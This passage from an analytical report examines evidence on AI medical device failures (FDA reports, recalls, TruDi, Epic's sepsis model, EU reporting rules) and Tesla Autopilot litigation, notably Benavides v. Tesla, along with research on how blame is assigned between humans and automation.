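| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

The 73% may be too high, since the counts that Babic and colleagues list work out to 65%. These gaps also may have nothing to do with AI. Two products account for most of the reports, so the percentages largely reflect how two companies fill in forms. One of those companies gets its information from customers at home, some of whom never answered its follow-up questions.

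An event's category can also be misleading. Both deaths in the sample were of people who used the glucose monitor, and both were reported as unrelated to it. In another case, a heart analysis wrongly cleared a patient who later needed urgent treatment. The company reported an injury, then traced the error to one of its human analysts. MAUDE also contains little about disuse, because doctors who find a program useless and ignore it are unlikely to report a malfunction.

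In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024), Handley, Krevat and colleagues reviewed 429 reports about AI devices to judge whether AI had played a part. They judged 108 (25.2%) possibly related to the AI, and another 148 (34.5%) contained too little information to tell. The true share could therefore be anywhere from nearly zero, if AI played no part in any of these cases, to about 60%, if it played a part in all of them. That range is too wide for a hospital to use in deciding whether a product is safe.

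### What recalls add

A recall is stronger evidence of a fault than a report, because it means a company has decided to correct or withdraw a product. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recalls involving 60 devices. The most common cause, errors in diagnosis or measurement, accounted for 109 recalls.

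About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, roughly double the share for all devices that took the same route to market. This is a share of recalls, and only about 3.4% of the devices had a recall in their first year. The age of the devices affects the comparison. If the FDA authorised a device in December 2023, Lee and colleagues could only find recalls from its first year. A sample with many young devices will therefore have a high share of early recalls even if the devices are no worse than others.

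Manufacturers bring nearly all AI devices to the US market by showing that they are similar to an existing product, a procedure that doesn't require a prospective test on patients. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). The odds were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies, and the researchers suggest this is perhaps because investors push for fast launches. But large companies may also sell more units and have better systems for catching faults, and the study did not measure how much people used each device. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

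Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices from authorisation until a recall or August 2024. They counted 43 recalled devices, while Lee counted 60 using a slightly longer version of the same FDA list. Because the two studies largely overlap, neither independently confirms the other.

| Type of device | Devices | Recalled |
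|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No clinical study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information about clinical studies | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
| Software only | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

The largest difference in the table is between software alone and software with hardware. A scanner with an AI feature has motors, cables and a patient table that can fail, and its maker may not have tested the AI feature on patients. If many of the devices without studies are scanners, part of their higher recall rate comes from the hardware. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for this. Ren and colleagues adjusted for it, and in their model missing information about clinical studies raised the recall rate by only 39%, with a 95% interval from 16% lower to 252% higher.

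Reported problems with how people used a device had a stronger association with recalls. Devices with such reports were recalled at 3.3 times the rate of those without, but that interval also includes no effect (0.97 to 10.71). Ren and colleagues counted an association as evidence of higher risk if their model gave it at least an 80% probability, a lenient standard. They recorded only whether anyone had ever reported a problem, so some reports may have followed the recall. Some of their data came from European safety notices, in which manufacturers announce corrective action, and such a notice may describe the same fault as the recall it is supposed to predict.

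The link with use problems is still worth pursuing because overreliance would be classed as a use problem. However, the category would also include the use of an expired test strip, and it doesn't separate the two.

### The TruDi navigation system

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In 2021 its seller, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the device. By then the device had been on the market for about three years, and the FDA had received eight reports about it, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. The FDA later received at least 100 more reports, according to *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by Tuoi Tre News.

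The later reports describe at least ten injured people. In most of these cases, the system allegedly showed surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. Fluid from around the brain reportedly leaked from one patient's nose, and a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another patient's skull. Two patients had strokes after damage to a carotid artery, which carries blood to the brain, and both sued in Texas. One patient's lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". If that is true, the surgeon was relying on a false position. The public can't check the records because they are under a court order.

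Acclarent denied the allegations, and both cases were ongoing in February 2026. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, said the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence" of a causal link between the injuries and the system or its AI.

Reports rose from about 2.7 a year (eight in three years) to about 25 a year (100 in roughly four years), a roughly ninefold increase. The number of reports per operation did not change if surgeons used the system nine times as often after 2021, but it rose more than fourfold if use only doubled. The FDA doesn't collect the number of operations. It may also receive several reports about one incident, and publicity can increase reporting, as it can in aviation.

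Even a higher rate per operation would not show that the AI was responsible, because other parts of the system or the patients could have changed at the same time. The two strokes are also weak evidence, because the same surgeon performed both operations. A more direct test would put an instrument at known points in a model skull and compare its true position with the one on the screen, with the AI features on and off. The NTSB used a similar approach when it tested Ford's camera with a phone. The skull test could show whether the AI version displays instruments in the wrong place, but a court would still have to decide whether that happened in these two operations.

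TruDi is an unusually visible case. According to Tuoi Tre News, at least 1,401 reports filed from 2021 to October 2025 concerned products on the FDA's list of AI devices, and at least 115 of those mentioned software, algorithms or programming. At least 16 reports said that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that its device had missed an abnormality in one case. It attributed some of the others to data display problems or "user confusion" but declined to explain each incident fully, so outsiders have to rely on the manufacturer's account of whether the person or the machine was at fault.

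The FDA also has fewer people to question such accounts. About 15 of the 40 AI scientists in its main unit for testing these devices left or lost their jobs in early 2025.

### The sepsis model that outsiders tested

Researchers discovered the best-known failure of a medical AI system by testing it. Hundreds of US hospitals used a model from Epic, a company that makes electronic patient record software, to warn of sepsis. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues applied the model to 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They identified the patients with sepsis from their medical records, without relying on the model's alerts.

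The model failed to flag 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), even though it flagged 18% of all patients. Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. When comparing a random patient with sepsis to a random patient without it, the model gave the patient with sepsis a higher score 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Epic's own figures for this measure had all been above 70%.

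Incident reports were unlikely to uncover this. A nurse who never receives an alert has nothing to report, and one who receives a false alert dismisses it without reporting it. The model was also part of the patient record system, and the FDA had not authorised it as a medical device, so hospitals had little reason to think of reporting problems to MAUDE. Finding the 67% miss rate required counting every patient with sepsis.

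Epic redesigned the model in 2022 and began recommending that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it, so the 2021 figures don't describe the current version. Also in 2022, the FDA said in guidance that software predicting sepsis counts as a medical device, and in 2024 it authorised another company's AI test for sepsis. Since 2025, a federal rule has required makers of certified record systems to give hospitals information about how their predictive tools were developed and tested, though the health department proposed in December 2025 to drop much of it. Hospitals would have learned from such information what Epic had measured, but they would still have needed to repeat the measurement on their own patients.

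### Europe's two reporting duties

European Union medical device law already imposes a duty to report serious incidents, and the EU's AI Act adds another. Under Article 73 of the Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if someone has died. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

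For AI that is a medical device or a safety component of one, Article 73 of the AI Act applies only to breaches of fundamental rights. Manufacturers report injuries under the medical device rules, whose deadlines are similar. If an AI program misses a stroke and the patient is left disabled, the manufacturer reports this under medical device law. If the program missed strokes far more often in one ethnic group, and this amounted to unlawful discrimination, the manufacturer would also have to report it under the AI Act.

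Article 73 was due to apply to AI in medical devices from August 2027. In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the high-risk rules for AI in regulated products until 2 August 2028. The European Commission has also proposed moving medical devices out of the part of the Act that applies these rules directly, so Article 73 may never apply to them in its present form.

European medical device law already addresses part of the problem Babic and colleagues identified. Manufacturers must report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents if it could change the balance of benefit and risk. For laboratory tests, they must also report a significant increase in wrong results above the rate they stated. A company can meet that requirement only if it counts correct results as well as errors, which reports to MAUDE don't require. But the company does its own counting, and it can't count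 wrong results that no doctor or patient discovers.

### What patients learn after an error

A patient harmed by a wrong AI reading will probably not learn about it from a public database. The reports do not name patients, and none of the 943 that Babic and colleagues examined gave the location of the event, so the patient depends on the hospital to explain what happened.

General rules on honesty apply whether or not AI was involved. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, expects them to tell patients about unanticipated outcomes of care. In England, healthcare providers must by law tell patients about incidents that cause significant harm, give a truthful account of the known facts and apologise. Neither rule specifically requires any mention of AI. A doctor could truthfully say "we missed the tumour on your earlier scan" and leave out that the software had missed it too.

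Newer laws mostly concern notice before anything goes wrong. Since January 2026, Texas has required healthcare providers to tell patients when they use AI in treatment, normally no later than the day treatment begins. California requires a disclaimer on clinical messages written by generative AI unless a licensed professional has reviewed them. These notices disclose that AI is in use, but not any errors that occur later.

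The patient has an interest in knowing all the likely causes of an error, including the AI. Other patients do too, because the same program may be reading their scans. The argument for leaving the AI out of the conversation is that naming it can sound like an excuse, especially if the doctor was responsible for the final decision and would have made the same mistake alone, as doctors often did in the Spanish simulation. The hospital could say what the software showed and when the doctor saw it, without claiming that it caused the error.

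To do that, the hospital must have kept the software's original output, its version number, and a record of whether the doctor saw the output before reaching a conclusion. If the software has since been updated, running the scan through it again may produce a different answer.

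## Court cases over crashes with driving automation

A lawsuit can uncover evidence that crash reports and investigations miss. During discovery, the stage before a US civil trial, each side can demand the other's documents and data and question witnesses under oath. A driver in a civil case usually has to answer, whereas the driver in the San Antonio Ford crash could decline to speak to investigators. Lawyers can also ask what the driver expected the automation to do, which no recorder can show.

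Most of this evidence never becomes public, because what the parties exchange stays private unless they file it in court or use it at trial. Lawsuits over Tesla crashes seldom reach trial because they are often dismissed or settled, according to Fortune (2025). One exception, *Benavides v. Tesla*, provides an unusually detailed account of what one driver believed about his car.

### A dropped phone in Key Largo

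In June 2025 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, decided which claims a jury could hear. Her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out the facts both sides accepted and notes where they disagreed.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home to Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The two-lane rural road had almost no lighting and ended at a T-junction with a stop sign. Autopilot limited its own speed to 45 mph there, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and travelling at 62 mph. The car crossed the junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

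The Tesla had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it sounded no warning and did not brake. Its collision warning and automatic emergency braking could work at up to 90 mph. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the emergency braking. The plaintiffs' engineering expert, Alan Moore, did not firmly conclude that the car should have braked.

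### What the driver expected

McGee testified that he knew Autopilot did not make the car self-driving and would not stop for signs or traffic lights, but that he had expected it to stop for a parked car. In Lee and See's terms, his trust distinguished between functions, but he was wrong to trust Autopilot with stopping for a parked car. This is better evidence of overtrust than anything in the NTSB's reports on the two Ford crashes, because McGee described a specific false belief, while neither Ford driver gave investigators an interview.

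McGee's testimony has weaknesses. He gave it after the crash, when he had reason to share the blame. On the night of the crash, he told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking and told police that he had been using cruise control. In the court's account of those conversations, he doesn't say that he expected the car to brake. About 66 seconds before impact, the dashboard had also displayed an alert that cruise control would not brake while he pressed the accelerator. He may have missed the alert or thought that emergency braking would still work.

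McGee said his beliefs came from information in the car and from videos he had probably watched online. In 2016 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had said that the radar would detect anything large or dense and make the car brake, and that this probably worked better with Autopilot on. McGee's belief was very similar, but there was no evidence that he had heard Musk say this.

In three months, the driver had received 23 "strikeouts", in which the car disabled Autopilot because he kept ignoring its warnings. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. On the day of the crash, he had already received one strikeout and was one warning away from a second. Tesla recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

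### The alleged defects

The plaintiffs argued that the car lacked three safeguards it should have had. The first would have kept Autopilot off on roads it wasn't designed for. According to the owner's manual, Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, was only for limited-access highways, yet drivers could switch it on almost anywhere. The second was a camera to check that the driver was watching the road, in place of a sensor that only detected force on the steering wheel. The third was automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate.

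Judge Bloom dismissed the claims of manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation but let the jury hear the claims about design and warnings. At that stage a judge reads the evidence in the way most favourable to the plaintiffs and decides only whether a reasonable jury could find for them, so her ruling did not mean that she agreed with the claims.

The expert evidence on cause was mixed. Mary Cummings, who testified for the plaintiffs, blamed McGee's complacency and his confusion about Autopilot. She conceded that his phone might have distracted him even without Autopilot, and that she had no study or data showing that the name confused users. Surveys such as Teoh's show that the name affects what people think is safe, but they can't show what McGee thought. Cummings's evidence about the strikeouts was stronger. After a later recall, Tesla began suspending Autopilot for drivers who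 repeatedly ignored warnings, and she thought that rule would probably have barred McGee from using it that day.

A survey that Tesla had commissioned in Germany also became public. In it, 47 of 675 drivers, or 7%, thought the car could drive itself. The same share of a million drivers would be 70,000 people badly mistaken about their cars, though Tesla could reasonably point to the other 93%.

### The missing crash data

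After a serious crash, a Tesla packages its camera and sensor data into a "collision snapshot" and sends it to the company. The plaintiffs asked for this data in May 2023, and Tesla told them and the court that it had never received a complete snapshot. The plaintiffs then obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol, which had kept them since the crash. In October 2024 their experts recovered the complete snapshot and found proof that the car had sent it to Tesla.

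Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that a hacker working for the plaintiffs found the data within minutes in a Starbucks near Miami airport. They also report a Tesla software engineer's testimony that somebody at the company had probably taken action to delete its central copy.

The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the data and asked Judge Bloom to declare that they had won the case. She refused. In her *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), she found that Tesla had been negligent, but that the evidence did not show it had deliberately withheld the data or tried to destroy it. She ordered Tesla to pay the costs its failure had caused.

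Some later coverage confuses this ruling with a harsher one. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* states that the trial judge in this case sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations in October 2025, but Electrek's earlier report shows that a different judge, Michael Robinson, made that finding in a separate lawsuit involving the cars' suspension.

The plaintiffs' experts used the snapshot to make a video of what the car had detected. The car had identified a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 mph, it covered those distances in 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. Tesla's lawyer told the jury that the video helped the company because it showed that an attentive driver would have had time to react. McGee acknowledged that he would have had a clear view for at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds.

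Whether a warning would have helped depends on when the car could have given one. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 300 feet to stop from 62 mph. A warning at 170 feet would only have let McGee slow to about 55 mph before impact. But the plaintiffs said that other data Tesla had produced late would show that the radar detected the Tahoe from more than 350 feet away. If so, a warning at that distance could have given him just enough room to stop.

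Future plaintiffs may not be able to recover data this way. The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has tightened access so much that he couldn't extract the data from a similar crash today. The car may also be gone before anyone thinks to examine it. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025), the lawyer Mike Nelson advises owners to ask their insurer to keep a wrecked Tesla until they know what happened.

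### How the award adds up to $243 million

On 1 August 2025, the jury assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and 67% to McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs. It valued their losses at about $129 million, of which Tesla owes only its share. The news article *Benavides v. Tesla* lists that share as $19.47 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, or about $42.6 million together. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which brings the total Tesla owes to $242.57 million.

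Thadani and Siddiqui report that before the trial, Angulo and the victim's sister refused a confidential settlement offer because they wanted the public to know what had happened. Tesla, which had won both of its earlier Autopilot trials, rejected a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). Leaving aside legal costs, rejecting it made financial sense if Tesla put the chance of a $243 million verdict below about 25%.

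In February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She wrote that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, Insurance Journal reports.

### Tesla's case on appeal

Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. It mainly argues that McGee alone caused the crash. He was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, he wasn't looking, and he admitted that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash. He knew it was his job to watch for the stop sign. Other drivers have run the same sign in cars without Autopilot. In its request for a new trial, Tesla (2025) also argued that the data dispute, Musk's statements and other crashes were prejudicial, and that Judge Bloom should have kept them from the jury.

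Business groups supporting Tesla point out in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that Florida law judges a product by the technology of its time. They argue that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented this crash and that the three missing safeguards were not standard. They also say that braking for objects outside the lane could make cars stop for imaginary hazards and cause collisions behind them, which was Ford's concern too. They argue that companies will add fewer safety features if adding one obliges them to add several more, and that a manufacturer should not have to insure the public against a reckless driver.

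These arguments are strong against the demand for braking outside the lane but weaker against the demand to restrict Autopilot by road. The car was already limiting Autopilot to 45 mph because it wasn't on a highway, so its software could identify the road as unsuitable. Since 2017, General Motors had been selling a system that worked only on mapped highways and tracked the driver's eyes. The NTSB had recommended both kinds of safeguard to Tesla that year. McGee might still not have watched the road without Autopilot, but he would have had to steer.

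The groups also state in their brief that McGee was steering with one hand while he looked for the phone. According to the June 2025 order, the car went on steering while he pressed the accelerator. The claim that such verdicts will lead to more deaths holds only if the features they discourage save lives. There is good evidence that automatic emergency braking does, but Cicchino found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes.

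The best legal argument of Tesla's supporters concerns punitive damages. Florida allows them only on clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for limits on such awards, argues that a company can't have committed either if it followed industry standards and someone else was mainly at fault. In 2025 a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages in the case of Jeremy Banner, who died in the Delray Beach crash, citing evidence that Autopilot was "state-of-the-art". But Judge Bloom, also applying Florida law, found that a reasonable jury could conclude that Tesla acted in reckless disregard of human life.

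Florida also generally caps punitive damages at three times compensation. The $200 million in punitive damages is about 1.6 times the plaintiffs' total losses but 4.7 times Tesla's share of them. Tesla and the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to base the cap on Tesla's share. The table shows what Tesla would owe, before interest, if its share of the compensation stays the same.

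| Result of the appeal | Tesla owes |
|---|---|
| The judgment stands | $242.6 million |
| Punitive damages fall to three times Tesla's share | $170.3 million |
| Punitive damages fall to the same amount as Tesla's share | $85.1 million |
| No punitive damages | $42.6 million |
| Judgment for Tesla | Nothing |

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending. Its latest update is from 9 July 2026.

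### The cases Tesla won or settled

Tesla won two trials in California in 2023. In the first, a Los Angeles driver said that Autopilot had made the car swerve into a kerb. Jurors told Reuters afterwards that Tesla had clearly warned that the car couldn't drive itself. The second concerned a crash in Riverside County that killed the driver and badly injured his two passengers. The driver had been drinking, and it was unclear whether Autopilot was on. The jury cleared Tesla by nine votes to three on the fourth day of deliberations, although Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* says it had no trouble doing so.

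The jury in the second trial had to decide whether the car had a manufacturing defect, so its verdict is weak evidence about whether Autopilot's design encourages overtrust. Benavides Leon and Angulo were also bystanders, standing beside a parked car, and had done nothing to cause the crash. A driver who sues may have to persuade jurors to overlook the driver's own carelessness.

Other cases have ended in confidential settlements, often shortly before trial.

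| Crash | Date of settlement |
|---|---|
| Mountain View, California, 2018: car hits a highway barrier | April 2024, the day before trial |
| Delray Beach, Florida, 2019: car hits a crossing truck | July 2025 |
| California, 2019: crash kills a teenager | September 2025, about a month before trial |
| Arizona, 2023: car using Full Self-Driving kills a pedestrian | June 2026 |
| Contra Costa County, California, 2023: car hits a parked fire truck | September 2026 |

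In the Mountain View case, Tesla asked the court to keep the settlement amount private and said it wanted to "end years of litigation", according to Associated Press' *Tesla settles lawsuit over man's death in a crash* (2024). Sri notes in *Tesla Settles 2019 Model 3 Autopilot Crash Lawsuit* that the Delray Beach settlement came days before the Miami trial. The teenager's case would have been the next to go to trial, but Tesla settled it too, as Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Another Fatal Crash Lawsuit Ahead of Jury Trial* (2025) reports. The lawyer who had won in Miami had planned to ask the jury in that case for more than a billion dollars.

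Tesla settled at least four Autopilot cases between the verdict and April 2026, according to EVXL's *Tesla Settles Florida Teen Wrongful Death Case Hours Before Trial* (2026). The Arizona settlement, described in The Next Web's *Tesla settles a fatal Full Self-Driving crash lawsuit*, did not end a federal investigation of the software. Electrek's *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* notes that by settling the fire-truck case, Tesla avoided a trial in which jurors would have heard Musk's claims about Autopilot.

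A settlement doesn't show that Tesla was at fault, because a company may settle to avoid legal costs or the risk of a huge award. It can help the family, who get money sooner and without the risk of losing at trial. But other drivers lose the chance to learn what the documents and data would have shown.

### Prosecutions of drivers and the Uber operator

Criminal courts have convicted people who were supervising automation, but not the companies that made it. In December 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot left a freeway in Gardena, California, ran a red light at 74 mph and killed two people in another car. The Tesla's driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter, and a judge sentenced him to two years' probation in 2023.

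Rafaela Vasquez, the operator of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, was charged with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. Prosecutors had found no basis for charging Uber in 2019, although the NTSB later criticised the company's safety practices.

A guilty or no-contest plea, much like a settlement, leaves evidence untested at trial. Vasquez's lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program, not the television show streaming on her other phone. If that was true, part of her distraction came from her job. No jury decided whether it was true, because the case never went to trial.

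Neither conviction establishes that the accused trusted the automation too much. A prosecutor has to prove that the accused drove or supervised dangerously, and a driver who distrusts Autopilot but looks away anyway can be just as guilty. Believing that the car would stop may make a driver's conduct more understandable, but the driver still has a duty to watch the road.

### Whether the names mislead

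Judge Bloom dismissed the misrepresentation claim in *Benavides* before trial, so the verdict did not settle whether "Autopilot" is a misleading name. The regulator NHTSA had already criticised the name for suggesting that drivers are not in control.

Another federal judge, Vince Chhabria, considered the name Autopilot in the fire-truck case. In May 2025 he dismissed a claim that Tesla had concealed information but allowed a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation to continue. He regarded the name as misleading and held that Musk's public statements could support the misrepresentation claim, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). At that early stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true. Tesla later settled the case, so it never had to answer them at trial.

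California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of false advertising in 2022, and an administrative law judge heard the case in 2025. In December 2025 the department adopted the judge's conclusion that Tesla's use of "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" had misled consumers. The judge had proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state, but the department gave the company time to change its marketing. In February 2026 the department announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California and would not face a suspension.

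Tesla buyers have also brought a class action over the company's "self-driving" claims. Tesla wants the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to end the case's class-action status, arguing that nothing proves all the buyers saw the disputed statement on its website, according to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*. The buyers respond that a court can infer from the evidence that they did, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver Defends Class Certification Based On Unfair ‘Self-Driving’ Claims* (2026).

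Advertising cases are about whether a claim would probably mislead an ordinary buyer, and they don't require a crash. A buyer might pay thousands of dollars because of a misleading name, discover the car's limits in the first week and supervise it carefully from then on. So a ruling that a name misleads buyers doesn't establish that the name makes them overtrust the car while driving.

### Why verdicts can't show how common overtrust is

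Tesla lost one of the three Autopilot trials described here. These trials are not a random sample of all possible cases, because the two sides decide which cases to settle. Even if they were, the 95% confidence interval for Tesla's true rate of losing would run from about 1% to 91%.

Suppose overtrust played a part in 40 of 100 crashes that lead to lawsuits. If the company settles 38 of those 40 cases and 50 of the other 60, juries will hear 12 cases, and two of them (17%) will involve overtrust. If, for the same 100 crashes, it instead settles 30 of the 40 and 58 of the other 60, juries will still hear 12 cases, but ten of them (83%) will involve overtrust.

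Jurors also decide different questions from the ones researchers study. In *Benavides* they had to decide whether a defect in the car had helped to cause the harm and how to divide the fault. Some may have believed that McGee overtrusted Autopilot. Others may have thought only that a car should stop offering Autopilot to someone who has ignored its warnings so many times. The 33% figure is their judgement of Tesla's responsibility, not an estimate of how often Autopilot leads drivers to look away.

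McGee may also have been an unusual driver, like the one who accounted for most of the lockouts in Mueller and colleagues' study. Tesla recorded McGee's strikeouts, and if it kept the same records for its other customers, it could count how many behaved as he did.

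## How people assign blame and how laws assign responsibility

The jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* assigned twice as much fault to the driver as to Tesla. Madeleine Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone suggests that people blame users too readily, but experiments support only part of her argument. Britain and the European Union have passed laws that move some responsibility from users to companies, but American doctors still carry most of the responsibility.

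### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a collision to protect the people inside. The operator has limited control over the system but absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation even if nobody planned it that way.

Her first case is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, when part of the reactor core melted. A valve had jammed open and cooling water was draining away. The operators had no direct reading of the water level and inferred it from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full, so they thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had also put off dealing with a pipe that kept clogging. Early headlines blamed human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems, but still wrote that the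 accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

Elish's second case is Air France 447. Airbus already knew that ice could block the airspeed probes and had begun replacing them, but had not yet done so on this aircraft. News coverage focused on the pilots. Elish also sees a bias in how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working properly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so under that standard a failed handover can only be the pilot's fault.

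She expected self-driving cars to create moral crumple zones too. Days after the Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault. Only the operator was later convicted.

Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. Investigators had already traced the accidents to the manufacturer's software when the public heard of them, nearly two years after the first. The technicians could not see the fault, and the machine had plainly not worked as designed. By contrast, Elish says the automation at Three Mile Island and on Flight 447 largely did work as designed.

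Elish chose these accidents to illustrate an idea, so they can't show how often it applies. She also doesn't measure how much control the humans had, and by her own account the Air France pilots had enough information to react. She extends the idea to drivers who rear-ended Google's test cars, although drivers who rear-end another car usually had plenty of control. A fairer test would compare a human and a machine that make the same mistake.

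### When a car and its driver both fail

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) ran that test with imaginary crashes that killed a pedestrian. Most of the cars had a main driver and a backup that could override it, and either could be a human or a machine. In some crashes, the main driver was steering safely until the backup wrongly intervened. In others, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the backup did nothing, so both were at fault. Participants rated each driver's responsibility on 100-point scales. The table shows the ratings when a human and a machine shared control and both failed.

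| Study | Participants | Version of the crash | Extra points of blame for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short description | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Short description | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | Choice between killing one person and killing five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Mock newspaper article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of the US population | Mock newspaper article | 2.6 |

In the second study, people gave a fully automated car 76 points of blame, but only 60 if a human was there as a backup, even though the car made the same mistake both times. This supports Elish's idea that a human can shield the technology from blame.

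But the effect was smallest in the only sample that represents the American public. Studies 4 and 5 used the same kind of article, so the drop from 10.7 points to 2.6 probably reflects who took part. The 2.6-point difference is probably real, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.3. But participants still held the company almost as responsible, giving the machine 66 points and the human 69. Awad and colleagues warn that juries may put too little pressure on carmakers, a stronger conclusion than their largest study supports.

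The results contradict Elish more clearly when only one driver made a mistake. In the first study, participants gave that driver about 64 more points than the other, and it made no reliable difference whether that driver was a human or a machine. Participants didn't shift blame to the human when only the machine had failed. Boeing's MCAS software was a real failure of this kind.

These experiments don't test an important part of Elish's argument, because participants read exactly who had done what. After a real crash, people learn this from police, companies and reporters, and Elish thinks early coverage often settles who made the mistake. The humans in the scenarios also had as much chance to prevent the death as the machines did, whereas the operators in Elish's cases had less, by her account.

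### Jurors who judge doctors

Mock jurors judge doctors who followed an AI system's advice more leniently than doctors who rejected it. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a drug or a dose five times as high. The doctor gave either the recommended dose or the other one, and the patient was harmed in every case. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, with higher ratings meaning a lower risk of liability.

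*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and Germany. The study also included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

| Doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
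|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard dose, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose, against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

The paper prints the 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint on a seven-point scale.

Comparing doctors who gave the same dose isolates the effect of the AI's advice. In 2020, a doctor who followed the advice scored 1.22 points higher than one who went against it, whichever dose they gave. In 2023, the difference among US adults was 0.42 points. Tacconelli and colleagues call their result a replication, and the pattern is the same, but the effect was about a third as large.

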